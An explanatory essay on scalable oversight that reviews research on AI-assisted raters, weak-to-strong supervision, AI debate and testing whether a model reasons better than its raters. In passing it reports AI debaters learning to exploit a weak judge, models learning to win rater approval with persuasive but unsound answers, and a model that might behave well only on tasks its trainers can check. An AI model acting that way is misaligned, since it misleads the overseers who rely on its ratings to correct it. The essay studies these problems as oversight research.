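Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of helping raters judge sentences on which their AI had low confidence, using different raters for each. Some raters saw the AI's full output, including its sources, reasoning, verdict and confidence level, while others saw only part of it. On the 280 hardest sentences, only showing search results with selected quotations clearly raised accuracy.

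The reason becomes clear when the results are split by whether the AI's own verdict was right:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. The quotations gave raters something to consider without giving them a conclusion. Warning raters that the AI could be mistaken didn't prevent them from relying on it too much.

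When raters who had seen the quotations voted on the 280 sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for raters without help. Not all of this improvement came from the assistance, because the helped raters worked later in the project and many of them already had practice.

In a final round, unassisted raters were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%, and using their verdicts on the hardest sentences brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made raters less accurate. Raters in this round spent about twice as long on each sentence as those in the first, although most of them had an assistant's output to read. Some of the improvement may come from the extra time.

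These results are discouraging for giving experts the same assistant, because if it stops helping ordinary raters once they have practised, it may do little for someone with 15 years in the field. But people who practise checking a sentence against web sources quite quickly become almost as good at it as they can be. A policy analysis contains so many separate claims that even an expert assessing it could miss something an assistant would find.

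*Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests that tools can make a large difference to human judgement. The same annotators checked three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set.

| What annotators had | Gain in the reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | +0.4 points |
| Also a model's notes on what a good answer needed | +1.1 points |
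| The full procedure, including search engines and language models | +3.2 points |

People working without help therefore added little more than the unguided language models had. Most of the benefit of human checking came from people who had guidance, looked things up, had a language model run the code, and then made up their own minds. The rules forbade them to rely entirely on a language model, and required a web search for factual claims. (The researchers measured the reward model's scores, not how many of the annotators' verdicts were correct.)

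A developer short of experts may do best to use an assistant to save the experts' time. In the 20-minute judgement of the coalition forecasts, checking facts took about seven minutes. An assistant could do most of that work by finding the ministers' quotations and listing the 40 past coalitions, without offering an opinion on whether 95% was justified. If this saved five minutes per judgement, the same experts could make a third more judgements in the same time.

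The developer could easily test whether the assistant saves experts time by having experts judge some comparisons with its evidence and others without it, then checking both sets of judgements against those of experts who had a whole day. The test should include some comparisons for which the assistant has found misleading evidence, because an expert in a hurry may trust a tidy list of 40 coalitions without asking which ones are missing.

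## Testing whether a model can reason better than its raters

Raters' mistakes don't necessarily limit the model. Enough labels will cancel out random errors, and a model might overcome systematic ones too. Judging an argument may be easier than producing one, so raters could reward reasoning they wouldn't have come up with themselves. The model may learn the rule behind most of its raters' verdicts and ignore the exceptions. Or two models could argue against each other and show a judge flaws the judge would have missed.

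### Judging an argument and producing one

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that in many fields, evaluating work is easier than producing it. People who could never play professional sport, for example, can tell who is winning. His main example is a large program written by a model. People are bad at finding bugs in such a program, but if a second model points to a line and supplies an input meant to make it fail, a programmer can run that input to check the report.

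Leike would extend this use of AI assistants in levels. People first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, such as confirming a single reported bug. They then use that assistant to judge harder tasks, such as whole programs, and the models they train on those tasks help them judge still harder ones. He admits he doesn't know how to tell which level a task is on, so he doesn't know when to trust the assistant. A model might learn to distinguish the levels before its trainers do, and behave well only on the tasks they can check.

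Some evidence supports the first step. In OpenAI's experiments with summaries, readers found more flaws when they saw critiques written by a model. Leike describes the effect as subtle.

Arguments are harder to check than programs because a rater can't run them on an input. Suppose a critic tells a rater that the 40 past coalitions come from countries with different constitutions. The rater can confirm this by looking up the constitutions. But to decide whether it invalidates the 25% base rate, the rater needs the same judgement they lacked before the critique. In the talk, Leike wondered whether society has a good system for working out which economic policies are good, and said he didn't know.

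He is more confident about research. He argues that if people couldn't evaluate research ideas more easily than they could invent them, nobody with a good idea could convince anyone else, and everyone would have to think of it independently. That is a fair point about a field that can argue over and test ideas for years, but a rater has 20 minutes to judge an answer.

### Learning the rule behind noisy labels

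A model that has read a great deal of good reasoning may need its raters only to indicate which of the things it knows they want. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by replacing the human raters with a weak model. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. The performance gap recovered is then

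$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 80% right when trained on correct answers but 70% when trained on the weak model's labels, the PGR is 50%. A strong model that only copied the weak model would have a PGR of zero.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing in pretraining as the smallest.

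| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | With the researchers' improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the largest student with the weakest supervisor, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels along |
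| Predicting which ChatGPT answer a person preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Still far from full recovery |

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, even though the researchers trained them to reproduce the supervisors' labels. The improvement on language questions came from rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted a label. This should help only if the student's predictions are better than the labels they contradict, and smaller students did slightly worse when trained this way.

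Results were worst on the task that most resembles using raters. Even on that task, the model only had to match human preferences to count as correct, so the experiment doesn't measure whether a model can learn to recognise sound reasoning from people who can't.

Training for longer also made some students worse. With unlimited data, a student would eventually learn to copy its supervisor perfectly. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall even before it had gone through the data once. On the preference task, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about five points, but finding the peak required correct answers.

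Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, whereas in the REALM simulation the largest model learned its raters' mistakes most thoroughly. One difference is that most labels in the simulation were wrong, so the wrong answer was the general pattern to learn. A weak model's errors may also be irregular, and so harder to learn than a simple rule like "prefer the longer, more confident answer."

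The researchers raise a similar worry. Future models will probably have learned a lot about how people judge things, so they may imitate a human rater's errors more easily than these students imitated a small model's. The researchers also note that their students had already been trained on text by people who could do the tasks well, which would make the results too optimistic for a model meant to surpass every human. This matters less to a developer who wants to use ordinary raters to train a model to reason like an expert, because the model has already been trained on a good deal of text by experts.

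### Later work on weak supervision

Research since 2023 has made the limits clearer. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's errors and concludes that the main limits come from the weak supervisor and the training objective. It also warns against training for too long. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of language models saved at different points in pretraining. Student models began to outperform their supervisors only after enough pretraining, and then fairly suddenly. In the paper's theory, a student's performance rises, then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias, much as raters' systematic errors remain when a developer buys more labels.

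*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that more weak labels can help or hurt the student model. Under one set of conditions, the student improves only if the number of labels falls within a certain range. Under another, more labels help if the student is large enough.

The best recent results come from discarding bad labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activity whether that model's answer was right. They then trained stronger models on only the labels that the network rated most likely to be right. The first row below gives average scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests, and the second gives scores on competition mathematics.

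| Weak model's score | Strong model before training | With randomly chosen weak labels | With trusted weak labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |

A model that solves 4% of competition problems can therefore supply labels that are nearly as useful as correct ones. But the strong models already scored far higher than their supervisors before training, and even randomly chosen weak labels produced most of the improvement. By Burns and colleagues' formula, the strong model in the first row would have a PGR of 78% with no training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the student's starting score, so their recovery figures aren't comparable with those from 2023.

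The filter has to be trained on correct answers, but these can come from a different test. A filter trained on one set of mathematics problems worked on another. The method did worse when the type of task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A developer would want to train the filter on resolved forecasts and use it on policy arguments, which may be a larger change than either of these. The method also relies on reading the rater's internal activity, which nobody can do for a human, so it would apply only to labels from a model.

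Another 2026 result suggests that laboratory successes may not hold up elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving methods for learning from weak labels and reached a PGR of 23% on a chat dataset. A group of Claude agents then reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production. The agents could also search for whatever worked because a server scored their attempts, and no such server exists for political analysis.

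### Letting two models argue

Suppose one model in a debate defends the 95% forecast for the coalition and the other defends 40%. The second can point out that ministers often quarrel in coalitions that survive. A judge who had never thought of that may see at once why it matters. Irving and Askell suggest in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a strong enough judge could follow arguments they couldn't have invented and check facts they wouldn't have known to look for.

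In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a test with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In a comparison condition called consultancy, one model argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the participant could question it.

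| Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with a group verdict by vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. The gain on a different question wasn't.

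The main result is smaller than it looks. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so participants who started at 41.3% and then answered at random would have gained almost nine points. Those in the consultancy condition started at 51.3% and could not have gained this way. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, which implies a margin of error of about ten points either way. Debate did change people's minds in the right direction, but this group may have ended up no more accurate than if they had guessed.

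Voting helped more, and Carro and colleagues found no further gain from having judges discuss the question before their final answer. When the researchers kept only verdicts in which judges reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the verdicts remained. A developer could train on those alone if it could do without the rest.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate better than consultancy. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates about disputed factual claims, and AI judges that role-played particular people were right 78.5% of the time.

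Carro and colleagues review earlier studies of debate, which had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. When the judge had the same information, debate didn't reliably beat having the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling which answers were right. That condition would hold for a strong model and an ordinary rater, but perhaps not for a model and the specialist it is meant to match.

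### The threshold conjecture

Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who will give up a bias when someone points it out ends up less biased, while one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed gives debaters a reason to confirm it. Debate would then help if the judge's ability is above some threshold and do harm if it is below. Majority voting has a similar threshold. They call the threshold for debate "only intuition", and add that the range between the two outcomes could be wide and that the threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it.

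Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges somewhat support the conjecture. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start with either a true or a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false, so debate mostly strengthened the model's initial belief.

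Other results show that if there is a threshold, it can't be one of knowledge about the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief, and the human judges improved while Gemma 3 4B got worse, even though the humans knew less at the start. The threshold may depend on how well the judge follows an argument, which these experiments didn't measure separately.

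The largest gap in the evidence is that Carro and colleagues' debaters had no practice at winning over these judges. Irving and Askell warned that honest debaters might win an experiment only because the dishonest ones hadn't yet learned to lie well. Researchers have begun training debaters, and Carro and colleagues mention two such experiments from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge and improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found less such exploitation with debate than with ordinary AI feedback.

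### When raters prefer the wrong arguments

All of this assumes that raters can recognise a better argument at some point, perhaps with help. If they can't, training will favour persuasive arguments, whether or not they are sound, and a more capable model will be better at finding them. Assistants and debaters trained on the same people's approval will have the same fault, and every measurement that relies on those people will show progress. Wen and colleagues' finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained illustrates this problem, although their set-up made it hard for the model to learn anything else.

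Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a forum post about handing AI safety research over to AI systems. He asked how people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could come to trust a model's arguments on the subject. He wanted one simple principle that gets around "garbage in, garbage out".

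In Yudkowsky's example, the foundation Open Philanthropy wants a model in 2020 that will say honestly whether its forecast of human-level AI around 2050 is groundless. It may train the model only on its own writing and judgements. But whenever it holds a contest for essays on what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to someone who says AI is even less of a risk than the foundation thinks. A model trained on those judgements would learn to be reassuring. Yudkowsky said that MIRI would have the same problem.

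The post's author agreed that training a model to say what its trainers want to hear would fail, and suggested training it to imitate trusted people doing small amounts of work. A model might simulate Yudkowsky working for three months. Several copies could then build and check a simulation of him working for six months, which would help them build a one-year simulation, and eventually one lasting decades. Each step is small, so the copies would mainly have to make sure that the next version wasn't pretending to share their aims. The trainers would check whether the model changes its mind in response to evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do, without needing to know which conclusions were right.

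Another commenter objected that ten people with three months each can't always do what one person can in six, because some thinking has to be done in sequence. He added that the research organisation Ought had tried roughly this with people and that "it did not work at all". Yudkowsky compared the plan to a chain in which people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, and so on up to 140. He also doubted that a model could simulate him without becoming dangerous itself.

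The author then conceded that the chain was mainly an illustration. He expected developers to train models mostly on tasks with automatic checks and add a little training on hard-to-check tasks at the end. The remaining disagreement was over whether ability learned on checkable tasks, together with that last step, makes a model trustworthy on questions nobody can check.

The reply still requires good judgement, but at an earlier stage, when someone chooses whom to imitate. A foundation that gives prizes to reassuring essays may well choose reassuring people. The plan works if those people and their copies would correct themselves given enough time. This is plausible for some people, but others spend years finding better reasons for what they already believed. Nobody has tested whether long chains of such copies improve or drift.

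Yudkowsky's example also assumes that the judges are wrong every time and that the model learns what a good argument is only from them. Real raters can see some flaws, particularly when someone points them out, and models also learn about argument from pretraining and mathematics. His argument depends on whether that knowledge carries over to policy or philosophy, which is untested. If it does, raters might only need to get the model to use it. If it doesn't, his example is close to what would happen on questions where raters share a misconception. The studies of weak supervision don't settle this, because their weak models had learned from correct answers and made the mistakes of a small model, whereas a panel of judges may all hold the same mistaken belief.

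### A procedure for testing a finished model

A developer can test whether a particular model reasons better than the people who rated it, even though it can't settle that argument in general. The model, its raters, and a copy of the model saved before it trained on their judgements all have to take the same tests. Without the copy, the developer can't tell whether a good result came from the raters' feedback or from pretraining.

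The developer can start with several hundred forecasting questions about events that haven't happened yet. The model and the raters each give probabilities, which the developer scores once the outcomes are known. Questions about past events could be scored sooner, but the outcomes may be in the model's training data or turn up in a search. The events should be mostly unrelated, since forty questions about one election provide little more evidence than one.

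The next test uses planted errors, as in screening. Leike recommends randomly showing each reader either the original answer or a version with a subtle flaw, and asking them to find the flaw if there is one. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that readers might notice the editing instead of the mistake, so the developer should make harmless edits to the originals too. Leike would have a model write many of the flaws, because people tend to plant ones that are easy to find. This test can be used even when no later outcome will show whether the reasoning was right.

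Experts then review answers from both versions of the model without knowing which version wrote each one. The experts should have had no part in the training, not even in writing a rubric. Otherwise a high score may mean only that the model has learned their tastes. This could have happened in Ye and Benton's experiment, where the same expert supplied the feedback and the final scores. Finally, ordinary raters judge the same answers under their usual time limit, so the developer can compare their approval with the experts'.

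The results below are invented. They assume 400 forecasting questions, 200 planted errors, and 400 reviewed answers from each version of the model.

| Measure | Ordinary raters | Outside experts | Model before raters' feedback | Model after raters' feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Planted errors found | 45% | 70% | 60% | 59% |
| Answers that raters approve | – | – | 62% | 78% |
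| Answers that experts approve | – | – | 55% | 54% |
| Answers that raters approve and experts reject | – | – | 17% | 29% |

This model reasons better than its raters. It finds more of the planted errors than they do and forecasts a little more accurately. But it already did both before it was trained on their feedback, and the feedback didn't improve either result. The raters' approval rose by 16 points. With 400 answers from each version, chance could explain a rise of about six points. The experts' approval hardly changed. The feedback apparently taught the model to write answers that raters like, without making its reasoning better or clearly worse.

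A developer would conclude from the third row alone that training had gone well, and might conclude from the first two alone that these raters were good enough, since the model surpassed them. To credit the raters with improving the model's reasoning, the developer would also need to see the experts' approval rise, for example from 55% to 68%, and preferably the share of planted errors found rise too.

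The experts' verdicts also call for caution. The experts missed 30% of the planted errors, so they probably approved some answers that contain mistakes. If they had found only 45%, as the raters did, their review would be weak evidence, and the developer would have to give them more time or look for better experts.

If each review takes an hour and two experts read every answer, reviewing the 800 answers costs about $178,000 at $111 an hour, less than 5% of the wage bill for 100,000 judgements of 20 minutes each. The developer should then ask the experts why they rejected the 116 answers from the trained model that raters had approved. If the same few faults keep coming up, such as a base rate from the wrong countries, the developer can teach its raters to look for them, but better instructions won't help much if nearly all the faults are ones only a specialist would notice.
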